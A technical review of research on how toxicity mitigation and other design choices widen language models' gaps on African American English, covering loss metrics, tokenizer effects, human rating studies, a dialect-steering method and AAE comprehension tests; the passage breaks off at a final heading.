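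### Comments, tweets and spelling

Both papers test on tweets, but neither trains on them. DAPT, for instance, trains GPT-2 further on online comments, which would probably make it somewhat worse at predicting tweets even if all the labels were correct. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the rise on nontoxic SAE tweets to this mismatch, called domain shift.

Domain shift could also affect the two dialects unequally. The SAE versions are tidier than the original AAE tweets, so they may resemble typical online comments more closely. In that case, further training on comments would widen the gap even if every toxicity label were correct.

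One way to check is to repeat the measurement on other sources. If the added gap is large on tweets but disappears on interviews with AAE speakers, Twitter's conventions are a likely explanation. If it appears in both, dialect is the more likely cause.

Spelling alone can change perplexity a lot. In one test, *The Dialect Tax* (2026) dropped characters from SAE texts with a probability of 0.15. The median perplexity ratio of damaged to original texts was 12.5 on one dataset, 9.6 on another and 2.1 on a third, so the same change can have very different effects on different texts. Dropping letters at random damages a text much more than writing "wit" for "with" does, but spelling could still explain part of GPT-2's initial ratio of 3 between AAE and SAE tweets.

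### Unequal token counts

Loss per token can also mislead because the two versions of a message can contain different numbers of tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to keep common words whole and break unusual spellings into pieces. The later pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers the average loss.

For example, suppose a tokenizer treats "disrespecting" as one token and splits "disrespectin" into "disrespect" and "in". The model gives "disrespecting" a probability of 0.01. It also gives "disrespect" a probability of 0.01, and then gives "in" a probability of 0.3:

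| Measure | "disrespecting" | "disrespectin" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Loss on the whole word | 4.61 nats | 5.81 nats |
| Loss per token | 4.61 nats | 2.90 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The model assigns the AAE spelling a lower probability, but the spelling's loss per token is lower. A researcher who looked only at loss per token would conclude that the model handles the AAE spelling better.

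The last row uses a measure that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the word:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A byte stores one plain letter, and an emoji takes several bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Bits per byte is also better for comparing models with different tokenizers. GPT-2 and the model that Welbl and colleagues trained split text differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable.

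But bits per byte can be misleading for paired texts, because AAE grammar can make a sentence shorter. "He nice" has 7 bytes and "He is nice" has 10. If a model's total loss is 12 nats on each, it assigns them equal probability, yet its loss is 2.5 bits per byte on the AAE sentence and 1.7 on the SAE sentence.

For paired texts, it is therefore best to compare the total loss on each text, without dividing by length, because the two versions mean the same thing. For unpaired texts, the loss has to be divided by length, and bits per byte is safer than loss per token.

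Measuring the added gap doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the AAE version of a message has 25 tokens, the SAE version has 20, and mitigation raises the loss by 0.2 nats per token on both. The added gap per token is zero, but the total loss rises by 5 nats on the AAE version and 4 on the SAE version. Mitigation has therefore made the AAE version less likely relative to the SAE one.

### Ratios, differences and averages

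The dialect gap should be measured as a ratio of perplexities or a difference in losses. Suppose mitigation doubles a model's perplexity on both dialects, from 50 to 100 on SAE and from 150 to 300 on AAE. The perplexity ratio stays at 3 and the dialect gap in loss stays at 1.1 nats, so the added gap is zero, even though the difference between the perplexities grows from 100 to 200.

Percentage changes in loss cause a similar problem. A rise of 0.5 nats is 12.5% of a loss of 4.0 but only 10% of a loss of 5.0, even though it multiplies perplexity by 1.65 in both cases. Since models usually start with a higher loss on AAE, percentages make the same increase in loss look smaller on AAE.

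Researchers also have to choose how to average over texts. If one tweet has a perplexity of 20 and another of equal length has a perplexity of 20,000, the average perplexity is 10,010, which mostly reflects the second tweet. Averaging the losses first and then taking the exponential gives about 632. In *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a suite that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of text, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of scientific papers, which dominated its average for the whole collection. Using the median of the ratios for individual pairs, as *The Dialect Tax* does, also limits the influence of a few unusual texts.

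Small test sets make the results noisier. Magnusson and colleagues aim for at least 100,000 tokens of each kind of text, five times as many as in a set of 1,000 tweets with 20 tokens each. Paired texts also reduce the noise, because much of the random variation in topic affects both versions.

### How much text the model has already read

Models usually predict text better with more context, so short texts tend to have a higher loss per token. Magnusson and colleagues found high perplexities on short posts from Gab, a far-right social network, and lower ones on long threads from other extremist forums. They think this difference is due more to length and has little to do with the kind of toxicity. Length could also inflate the dialect gap in unpaired tweets, because the tweets that the dialect classifier most confidently identifies as AAE are shorter than average.

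Some software joins many short texts together to save time, so the model reads several AAE tweets before it predicts the next one. This probably lowers its loss on AAE, because it can pick up the dialect from the earlier tweets. Scoring each text separately is closer to what happens when someone starts a new conversation.

Perplexity can also test whether a model adapts to the dialect of the preceding text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measures perplexity on all four combinations of an AAE or SAE opening with an AAE or SAE continuation. After an AAE opening, a model that adapts to the writer should assign lower perplexity to an AAE continuation than to an SAE one. Running this test before and after detoxification would show whether the method had weakened this adaptation, which an average over whole tweets doesn't isolate.

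### Why output filtering barely changes the loss

In output filtering, a toxicity classifier rejects drafts after the model has written them. Xu and colleagues measured the model's perplexity without the filter, so filtering could not change it. Welbl and colleagues instead treat the model and the filter as one system, which has its own probability of producing each text. They prove that filtering can raise this system's loss only slightly, however biased the classifier is.

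The simplest version of the system works like this:

1. The model writes a draft x, with its usual probability p(x).
2. If the classifier approves the draft, the system accepts it. If not, the system still accepts it with a small probability ε (epsilon), the minimum acceptance rate.
3. If the system rejects the draft, it returns to the first step.

The minimum acceptance rate, ε, prevents the system from running forever when the classifier flags every draft. Let c(x) be the probability that the system accepts draft x, which is 1 if the classifier approves the draft and ε if it doesn't. The probability that an attempt produces x and the system accepts it is p(x) × c(x). Summing this over all possible texts gives Z, the probability that an attempt produces an accepted draft.

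The system can output x on its first attempt, after one rejection, after two rejections and so on. Each rejection has a probability of 1 − Z, so the total probability of x is

q(x) = p(x) × c(x) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) × c(x) / Z

Since Z is a probability, it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. And c(x) is never less than ε. Therefore

q(x) ≥ ε × p(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality. Dividing by n, the number of tokens in x, then gives

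−ln q(x) / n ≤ −ln p(x) / n − (ln ε) / n

The left side is the system's loss per token, and the first term on the right is the loss of the model alone. So filtering can raise the loss by at most −(ln ε) / n.

With ε = 0.01 and a 30-token text, the limit is 4.61 / 30, or about 0.15 nats per token, even though the system may reject 99 out of 100 drafts of a kind the classifier disfavors.

Suppose half of a model's drafts are in AAE, and the classifier flags all of them but none of the SAE drafts. The system then accepts 50.5% of all drafts, and about 1% of those are in AAE. For 30-token texts, the loss rises by 0.13 nats on AAE and falls by 0.02 on SAE, which adds 0.15 to the gap. AAE has almost disappeared from the output, but the added gap is only a fifth of the gap that Welbl and colleagues found before any mitigation.

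The limit is so low because the filter reduces the probability of a text only once, and the loss spreads this reduction over every token. It becomes even lower for longer texts:

| Tokens in the text | Largest possible rise, ε = 0.01 | Largest possible rise, ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 nats | 1.84 nats |
| 30 | 0.15 nats | 0.61 nats |
| 100 | 0.05 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 500 | 0.01 nats | 0.04 nats |

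With the smaller ε, the system almost never accepts a draft that the classifier rejects. Even so, the loss on a 500-token text can't rise by more than 0.04 nats.

Picking the least toxic of several drafts has no fixed minimum acceptance rate, so this exact limit doesn't apply. Welbl and colleagues calculated that picking the least toxic of four would raise the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 nats on average for Wikipedia sentences about six groups of people. They didn't report the same calculation for AAE.

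GeDi can produce a much larger added gap because it changes the probability of every token. If it makes each AAE word in a message slightly less likely, the reductions add up.

Removing documents before pretraining resembles filtering a model's output. If a model had learned its training data perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on what remains would be equivalent to filtering the original training data. If the new model also learned perfectly, it would have the same small rise in loss and the same bias as the filtered system. Real models learn imperfectly and get worse at patterns they rarely see, which is probably why filtering C4 caused measurable damage. But even when loss rises only slightly, the filter may have removed AAE text.

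A large increase in the loss gap on well-matched texts after mitigation shows that mitigation has made the model worse at AAE. The model may still be unsafe for AAE speakers to use even if the gap barely widens.

### What an average can hide

Damage to a rare feature of AAE can also have little effect on the average loss. Habitual "be", one of the dialect's best-known features, appears in about 44 of every 10,000 sentences in AAE tweets. Suppose each sentence has 12 tokens and mitigation raises the loss on every habitual "be" by 5 nats, making the model about 150 times less likely to predict it. The average loss would rise by only 0.002 nats per token.

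An improvement on common words like "the" could hide a decline on words that matter more to AAE speakers, because a small share of the vocabulary can account for much of the total loss. Magnusson and colleagues calculated how much each vocabulary entry contributed to the loss of Pythia, a family of openly available models, on popular websites. About 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of the total.

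They also compared Pythia models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had a lower perplexity on every kind of text, but the smaller one was better at predicting 8.5% of vocabulary entries on popular websites and 32.1% on tweets from TwitterAAE. Of those entries in the tweets, the smaller model was better on the AAE tweets for 77.6% and on the SAE tweets for 71.3%. The difference isn't large, but it means some entries were harder for the larger model only in AAE.

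Recording the loss on individual words would make this kind of damage easier to find, because the surrounding words would no longer dilute the result. Researchers could mark each habitual "be", each "finna" and each word that follows an absent copula, then compare the model's loss at those points before and after mitigation.

Even a detailed analysis of loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Magnusson and colleagues ranked six models by their perplexity on TwitterAAE and by their results on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation between the rankings ranged from −0.72 to 0.60, depending on the test. Six models are too few to establish how the measures relate, and the researchers advise against reading much into these numbers. But the results don't support substituting loss on AAE tweets for tests of whether a model understands a question in AAE. Loss also can't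 replace human ratings of what the model writes, which both 2021 papers also collected.

### Loss on AAE in later evaluation suites

The two 2021 experiments tested models that are tiny by current standards, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Some later evaluation suites test newer models on AAE, but they mostly report a finished model's dialect gap rather than how much mitigation widened it.

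*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, reports perplexity on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues collected. Perplexity was higher on AAE at every model size. It fell at about the same rate on both dialects as models grew, so increasing model size didn't close the gap over the sizes tested.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) has the largest comparison, covering 30 models from 12 organizations. It uses 50,000 tweets from each dialect group and reports loss in bits per byte, so different tokenizers don't distort the comparison. Every model did noticeably worse on AAE. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT had the best overall result, at 2.114 bits per byte on AAE and 1.506 on SAE. Over 50 bytes, that difference adds up to about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

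The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The AAE and SAE tweets aren't paired, so they may differ in topic and predictability. Magnusson and colleagues also found that HELM loaded the tweets incorrectly, turning emojis into strings of computer code. If the two sets contain different numbers of emojis, this could have made the gap look larger or smaller. The error makes the third decimal place meaningless, but it seems unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

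HELM also found that the models with the lowest loss on these tweets often did not do best on its practical tasks. For example, OPT and GPT-J had among the lowest losses on the tweets, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy across the practical tasks. This is another reason not to choose a model for AAE speakers by loss alone.

Magnusson and colleagues corrected the emoji error and included the tweets in *Paloma*, with the two dialects as separate domains. But the main charts average the dialects together, which hides any gap between them. A model that got better on SAE and worse on AAE could have the same average as before. Anyone who runs the suite can report the two results separately.

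The suite would work well for measuring the added gap because its rules keep the tokenizer, the order of the training data and the test format the same. A developer could train two models that differ only in whether a toxicity filter removed documents from the training data, then compare how much the loss changes on each dialect. *Dolma* (2024) similarly uses loss on TwitterAAE as one of many measures for comparing ways of preparing forum conversations for training.

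Including AAE in a suite doesn't guarantee that people will test on it, though. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) evaluates its models on seven of *Paloma*'s sources, all standard collections such as Wikipedia and C4, but not on TwitterAAE.

Outsiders can't measure loss for many commercial models. Computing it requires the model's probability for every token in a text the model didn't generate, and a company may not provide those probabilities. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used perplexity to estimate how familiar models were with AAE, but had to leave out GPT-4 because OpenAI's API didn't allow the calculation. Measuring how much mitigation widened the gap also requires a version of the model from before mitigation, which usually only the developer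 has.

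## Judging the text that detoxified models write

People can rate a model's text even when the company won't release the probabilities needed to calculate its loss. These ratings can also show the effects of output filtering, which barely changes the loss. Both 2021 papers collected human ratings, but only one found that detoxification made the text noticeably worse.

### Detoxified GPT-2 on AAE prompts

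Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 SAE tweets as prompts and had GPT-2 continue them for 30 tokens, with and without detoxification. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each prompt with two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose between them on four criteria:

| Criterion | What the workers looked for |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text |
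| Topicality | Text that is relevant and follows logically from the prompt |
| Fluency | Coherent text, even if the grammar isn't perfect |
| Style | The same tone, word choice and grammar as the prompt |

Three workers judged each item. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality too. More than 80% of workers found GeDi's continuations less topical than plain GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT reduced fluency. The detoxified models did even worse on all three quality criteria when given AAE prompts. The drop was largest for topicality, where workers preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often on AAE prompts as on SAE prompts.

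GPT-2 was already worse at continuing AAE than SAE before detoxification. When Groenwold and colleagues had it continue AAE and SAE versions of the same tweets, raters thought the SAE continuation fit its context better 48.7% of the time and the AAE continuation 36.7% of the time. But Xu and colleagues' workers compared two continuations of the same prompt, so GPT-2's original weakness affected both options. The larger drop on AAE prompts therefore suggests that detoxification widened the gap. The preference rate doesn't measure how much it widened, because it counts how often the detoxified model lost and not by how much.

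In one example, the AAE prompt is about confronting a man for "disrespectin a female" and ends with the writer telling him "I might be a Virgin". Plain GPT-2's continuation was sexually explicit but on topic. PPLM's was "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'", and GeDi's was a string of fragments about an "unlimited number of vistors". Given the same prompt in SAE, PPLM continued sensibly with "in order to get him to leave me alone".

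The two prompts differ in more than grammar, though. The AAE version refers to the man with the "-a" form of the n-word and the SAE version calls him "this guy", so the toxicity classifier may have reacted mostly to that one word. At least one prompt in the study was an outright insult. Changing the subject may be the best response to an insult, but it lowers the topicality score. Xu and colleagues split their results by dialect but not by whether the prompt was toxic, so we can't tell how much toxic prompts affected the results.

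The study also used only 50 prompts, so a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The direction of the result is more convincing than any single number because quality fell further on AAE across several methods and criteria.

### Why the other raters saw almost no damage

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. The raters said whether each one was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. These are the average scores, where 1 is best:

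| Model | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The largest change was an improvement, in how consistent PPLM's text was with the prompt.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Welbl and colleagues didn't test GeDi, which did very badly on topicality in the other study. But both tested PPLM and output filtering, so there must be other reasons too.

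One reason is that the raters saw different kinds of text. Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the evaluation and cut every continuation at the end of a sentence, while Xu and colleagues stopped after 30 tokens, even mid-sentence. The raters also answered different questions. Two continuations can both be fully comprehensible and score 1, even if almost everyone would prefer the first. A forced choice records that preference, but a rating scale on which nearly everything scores 0.98 doesn't.

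The most important difference for AAE is the choice of prompts. Welbl and colleagues took the prompts for these quality ratings from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of web text, and didn't split the ratings by dialect. If one prompt in a thousand is in AAE, a sample of 300 will probably contain none, so a model could fail on every AAE prompt and still get the scores in the table.

They also collected 100 continuations of AAE tweets and 100 of SAE tweets from each of two models, using the same evaluation protocol. That protocol includes the quality questions, so quality ratings for each dialect may well exist, but the paper reports only the toxicity results.

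### Toxicity scores and human ratings by dialect

Those toxicity results show why automatic scores are a poor way to compare dialects after mitigation:

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | SAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with a continuation that Perspective API scores as toxic | Unmitigated | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| | Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human toxicity rating | Unmitigated | 0.11 | 0.10 |
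| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings are much lower partly because they average over single continuations, while the automatic measure counts a prompt if any of its continuations scores above 0.5. It is therefore more useful to compare the dialects within each measure. Automatic scores were higher for AAE prompts both before and after filtering, but human ratings were about the same for both dialects.

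A biased classifier could produce this pattern. In this invented example, a model is equally toxic in both dialects. The classifier catches 80% of its toxic texts, but it also flags 4% of harmless AAE texts and 2% of harmless SAE texts:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Flagged, AAE | Flagged, SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 9.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.8 |

Once mitigation has removed most of the toxic text, most of what the classifier flags is harmless, so its dialect error has a larger effect on the ratio between AAE and SAE prompts. In the real data, that ratio rose from 1.2 to 1.6 after filtering.

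Welbl and colleagues found other evidence that false alarms make up a larger share of flagged text after mitigation. Raters considered far fewer of the mitigated models' continuations scoring above 0.75 toxic than expected from their scores. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unmitigated model's flagged continuations and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's.

However, the human ratings don't rule out a difference between the dialects. Given the standard errors, the filtered model's average rating could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 lower to 0.08 higher on AAE prompts.

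### Who should judge

Xu and colleagues didn't mention AAE in their instructions to workers, and Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some of their raters may not have known about reclaimed words. This matters because people who don't speak AAE often misunderstand it. As evidence, Groenwold and colleagues cite an experiment in which Taylor Jones and colleagues tested how accurately court reporters transcribed the dialect.

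Suppose the prompt is "He be at the gym" and the two continuations are "so he'll call you when he gets out" and "so he stay in shape". The second fits better because habitual "be" means he goes regularly. A rater who reads the prompt as "He is at the gym right now" will choose the first. That rater may also mistake AAE grammar for bad writing and prefer whichever continuation switches to SAE.

These mistakes probably don't explain why the detoxified models did worse on AAE. Random misreadings pull preference rates toward 50%, and a bias toward SAE would favor a model that avoids AAE. The toxicity results are less reliable, because if workers mistook AAE for rudeness, they would have rated plain GPT-2's continuations as too toxic and made detoxification look more effective than it was.

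Raters should also judge some text that people wrote, because dialect can affect their answers even when no model is involved. Groenwold and colleagues asked raters which of two endings a machine had probably written. When people had written both, raters picked the SAE ending 48% of the time and the AAE ending 31%. When GPT-2 had written both, they picked the SAE ending 37.3% of the time and the AAE ending 42.1%. The gap in the GPT-2 results is only about 5 points, but compared with the results for human text, it is a shift of about 22 points toward picking the AAE ending as machine-written.

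Hiring AAE speakers would prevent many misreadings, but they don't always agree with each other. In *Data Caricatures*, the three AAE speakers' kappa for whether a text reinforced stereotypes was −0.02. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same. If two raters each call a different 5 of 100 texts stereotyped, they agree on 90 texts, but kappa is −0.05. This probably doesn't fully explain the low kappa in *Data Caricatures*, because the annotators thought about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. At that rate, a kappa of −0.02 means they agreed on only about 62% of texts, roughly what chance would produce.

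Agreement was much higher in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, where three speakers compared pairs of continuations. Their agreement was 0.66 on which continuation better matched the writer's dialect and 0.71 on whether the AAE sounded exaggerated, using AC1, a measure that is more reliable than others when one answer is very common. Comparing two texts on a specific question is probably easier than deciding whether a single text is a stereotype. When speakers disagree about offensiveness, reporting the spread of answers is better than reporting only the average, since a text that a third of them find insulting is a problem even if the majority doesn't mind.

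Speakers' judgments of authenticity need a human baseline as well. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval and colleagues had Black Americans who knew AAE rate continuations from −2 to 2 on whether they contained AAE features. The raters were not told who or what wrote them. Real AAE tweets averaged −0.57, while GPT-4o mini's continuations of such tweets averaged 0.99. A model that maximized this rating would write more conspicuous AAE than people do.

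### The audit of "silent correction"

More recent work mostly tests whether finished models make AAE text more like SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests this on six open models from 2024 and 2025 with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

The audit first checks whether a model gives a tweet the same sentiment label, such as positive or negative, in both dialects. Because a faulty translation could also change the label, the researchers introduce a measure called conditional dialect group invariance (cDGI):

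cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that AAE label = back-translation label)

The measure includes only tweets whose back-translation into AAE native speakers found natural. A score of 100% means that dialect never changes the label.

In a second test, the model reads the opening of a tweet and chooses between an AAE continuation and an SAE one:

| Model | Same label, all pairs | cDGI | Chose AAE after an AAE opening |
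|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 84.9% | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 40.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Phi-3 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 52.5% | 44.6% |

The researchers conclude that translation errors explain little of the disagreement, since cDGI is only slightly higher than the plain agreement rate. But cDGI doesn't show that dialect explains the rest. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet, so they may be unreliable at this task. Measuring how often each model changes its label between two SAE paraphrases of the same tweet would separate unreliability from an effect of dialect.

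The multiple-choice results are fragile too. When the researchers cut the tweets at a different point, Phi-4 chose AAE about 60% of the time instead of 40%. They attribute the rise to awkward joins between the opening and the continuation, which can repeat or skip words when it comes from the other version of the tweet.

They therefore rely more on a third measure, which adds up the model's preference for the SAE continuation after each kind of opening:

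bias = [ln P(SAE | SAE opening) − ln P(AAE | SAE opening)] + [ln P(SAE | AAE opening) − ln P(AAE | AAE opening)]

The score was positive for all six models, wherever the researchers cut the tweets. However, a model could adapt well to the writer's dialect and still get a positive score if AAE spellings are harder to predict after any opening. The result shows that these models assign higher probability to SAE overall, but it doesn't show that they ignore the writer's dialect.

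For every model, the bias was largest in tweets with negative concord, such as "ain't nobody". It was smaller in tweets with markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", and smaller still in tweets with words like "finna" and habitual "be". These comparisons are between different tweets, so the features may not cause the differences. For instance, the measure adds up log-probabilities over the whole continuation, so longer tweets can produce larger values. Removing only the negative concord from each tweet would be a better test.

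### Steering models back toward AAE

The same researchers tried to reduce the bias by changing the models' hidden states, much as PPLM does. Their method needs no classifier and no retraining:

1. They run 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through the model and average the difference between the hidden states in each layer. This gives a "dialect direction" that points from SAE toward AAE.
2. They add noise to the AAE features in 1,200 other sentences, then restore the original hidden states one layer at a time. The four layers where this does most to bring back the model's preference for AAE become the ones to steer.
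3. While the model runs, they add the dialect direction to the hidden states in those four layers:

new hidden state = old hidden state + β × layer weight × dialect direction

The setting β controls the strength, and layers that mattered more in the second step get a larger weight.

After an AAE opening, steered models chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Their choices after SAE openings changed by no more than 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and math tests stayed within the margin of error. But steering too hard caused damage, and at the highest setting Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2.

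Three AAE speakers from the research team then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings, without knowing which was which:

| Judgment | Steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Better match for the writer's dialect | 73.0% | 9.8% |
| More natural | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| Exaggerated AAE | 5.1% | 35.2% |

The last row is surprising because one might expect steering models toward AAE to produce more caricature. Apparently the unsteered models often exaggerated AAE when they used it.

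It is unclear whether steering could repair the damage from toxicity mitigation. The researchers left posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms out of the human comparison because models often refuse or rewrite them, and those are the posts where mitigation is most likely to interfere. They also didn't report whether steering made the output more toxic. If a model's dialect direction overlaps with its toxicity direction, steering toward AAE could partly undo the mitigation.

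### Whether models use AAE grammar as speakers do

Dunlap and McCoy counted features per 10,000 sentences in 1,000 life stories from each of their three models and compared them with real interviews:

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

GPT-4o mini almost never wrote "ain't" in these stories, but it dropped the copula 1.8 times as often as the interviewees did. So the model doesn't simply use AAE features less often than people do.

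The counts for "ain't" are the most reliable because software only has to find a word. Dunlap and McCoy's detectors were at least 96% accurate for every feature, but accuracy is less informative for rare features. People dropped the copula in about 3.5% of sentences, so a detector that never found a case would also be about 96% accurate.

Dunlap and McCoy suggest that training models to avoid harm may suppress grammar that people consider improper. If so, mitigation causes some of the mismatch, but they had no earlier versions of the models to test this on. All three models are also old and were fairly small even for their time.

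### Whether a model should answer in AAE

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English. The AAE messages contained 63 distinctive AAE features and the replies contained only 2, so the model kept 3% of them, compared with 78% for SAE. The low AAE figure doesn't necessarily mean the replies were bad, since there is no particular reason for a reply to repeat someone's habitual "be", while features like the "-s" in "that helps" turn up in almost any SAE text.

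Native speakers then rated the replies. On average across eight varieties, including AAE, Indian English and Jamaican English, they rated the replies 15% more condescending than replies to standard American and British English, and 9% worse on understanding of the message. Replies to AAE were the only ones they didn't rate as more stereotyping.

Telling the model to imitate the writer's style didn't help. Across all ten varieties, GPT-3.5's imitations seemed 9% more stereotyping than its ordinary replies and showed 6% less understanding of the messages. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's but were 18% more stereotyping. For the two standard varieties, that increase was 39%, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated everyone's dialect. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE.

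Better prompts can reduce the problem. Sandoval and colleagues gave models two to five examples of real AAE, and on average the raters disagreed that the results mocked Black speakers. The exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which averaged 0.14 on the scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets. Some individual outputs were also much worse than the averages suggest. One rater strongly agreed that a passage by another model, Mixtral, was mocking. It was full of spellings like "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up".

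People may not want a chatbot to write AAE, even if it does so well. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in several situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most answers favored either SAE or an option to switch. SAE was especially popular for email, while more people accepted automatic matching of the user's variety for text messages. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers, though people preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Participants in that study judged other people's conversations, so they might feel differently about a chatbot they used themselves.

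Dunlap and McCoy worry that companies could profit from Black speech without crediting or paying the people it came from, a concern that better imitation wouldn't resolve. They leave open whether anyone should build models that reproduce AAE accurately.

The counterargument is that always writing in SAE implies it is the only proper English. This argument is strongest when the model writes on the user's behalf. Finishing someone's AAE text message in SAE changes how that person sounds, but answering their question about bus times in SAE does them no harm, provided the chatbot understood the question.

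### What counts as a good score

The same output can therefore be a success in one setting and a failure in another:

| Task | Good result | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a text message in AAE | Keeps the writer's dialect without exaggerating it | Fluency as judged by people who don't know AAE |
| Answer a question in AAE | Understands it and gives a useful, respectful answer | Number of AAE features in the answer |
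| Write AAE on request | Speakers rate it like real AAE, and feature counts match | Authenticity ratings without a human baseline |
| Turn an AAE draft into a formal email | Writes SAE and keeps the meaning | How closely the dialect matches the draft |

This means that the drop in style Xu and colleagues found matters less for a chatbot than for a writing assistant. The drops in topicality and fluency matter for both, because someone who writes about confronting a rude man doesn't want a response about Michigan from either one.

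It also means that choosing AAE 100% of the time after an AAE opening shouldn't be the target for the steered models, because some users will want to continue in SAE, particularly in a work email. If an app lets people set their preference, as many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted, a better score would be how often the model follows that setting, measured separately for people who choose AAE and people who choose SAE.

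## Testing whether models understand African American English

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "My mama been stopped taking them pills" and asks what to do next. In AAE, this means she stopped a long time ago. A chatbot that misinterprets it as meaning she just stopped may reply with clear, grammatical advice about the first few days without the drug. Raters scoring fluency will rate this reply highly. Loss won't reveal the mistake either, because it measures only how well the model predicts text.

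A comprehension test needs a task that the model will fail if it misreads the text. Researchers have asked models to rewrite AAE, solve problems written in it and answer shoppers' questions. They tested only finished models, not versions from before toxicity mitigation, so their results show dialect gaps but do not by themselves show that mitigation caused them.

### Rewriting AAE in SAE

In 2023, Deas and colleagues had language models translate between the two sides of their 346 text pairs. A model can't reliably put "he faded" into SAE unless it knows that the phrase means "he's high". AAE speakers then rated rewrites of 100 sampled texts from 1 to 5. These are the averages for rewrites from AAE into SAE:

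| Who rewrote the text | Resembles SAE | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.99 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4 | 4.74 | 3.96 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4.67 | 3.80 |
| GPT-3 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 3.61 | 4.45 |

The three GPT models wrote convincing SAE but lost more of the meaning than people did. For instance, "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers. GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break", which scored 5.0 for dialect and 1.5 for meaning.

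Flan-T5, a smaller Google model that the researchers trained on 72 extra pairs, shows why both ratings are necessary. In one text it left "he faded" unchanged, which keeps the meaning whether or not the model understands the phrase. Automatic measures of word overlap also reward copying. On ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the human rewrite, repeating the AAE text unchanged scored 77.4, while GPT-4 scored 68.9.

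The researchers read the outputs and found that models seemed to understand "ain't", double negation and habitual "be". The models had more trouble with forms that have a different meaning in SAE, such as "been" for the distant past and "it" for "there". GPT-4 also misread the "-a" form of the n-word, writing "someone" where the speaker meant himself.

Some of the lost meaning may come from removing offensive words. GPT-4 removed 84% of them when it turned AAE into SAE, but only about a fifth in the other direction. Its rewrites into SAE scored lower for meaning than its rewrites into AAE, by 1.29 points on texts with offensive words and by 0.56 on texts without any, so removing these words can't explain the whole difference. Mitigation could be the reason GPT-4 avoids them.

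Rewriting into SAE and rewriting into AAE are also different tasks. A model can turn SAE into passable AAE by keeping most of the words and adding a few dialect features, which easily preserves the meaning. Asking it to paraphrase SAE in SAE would show how much meaning it loses even when the dialect stays the same. The ratings are noisy too. One human rewrite scored 1.5 for meaning, although it did little more than change "they sayin'" to "they're saying that".

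### Filling in a hidden phrase

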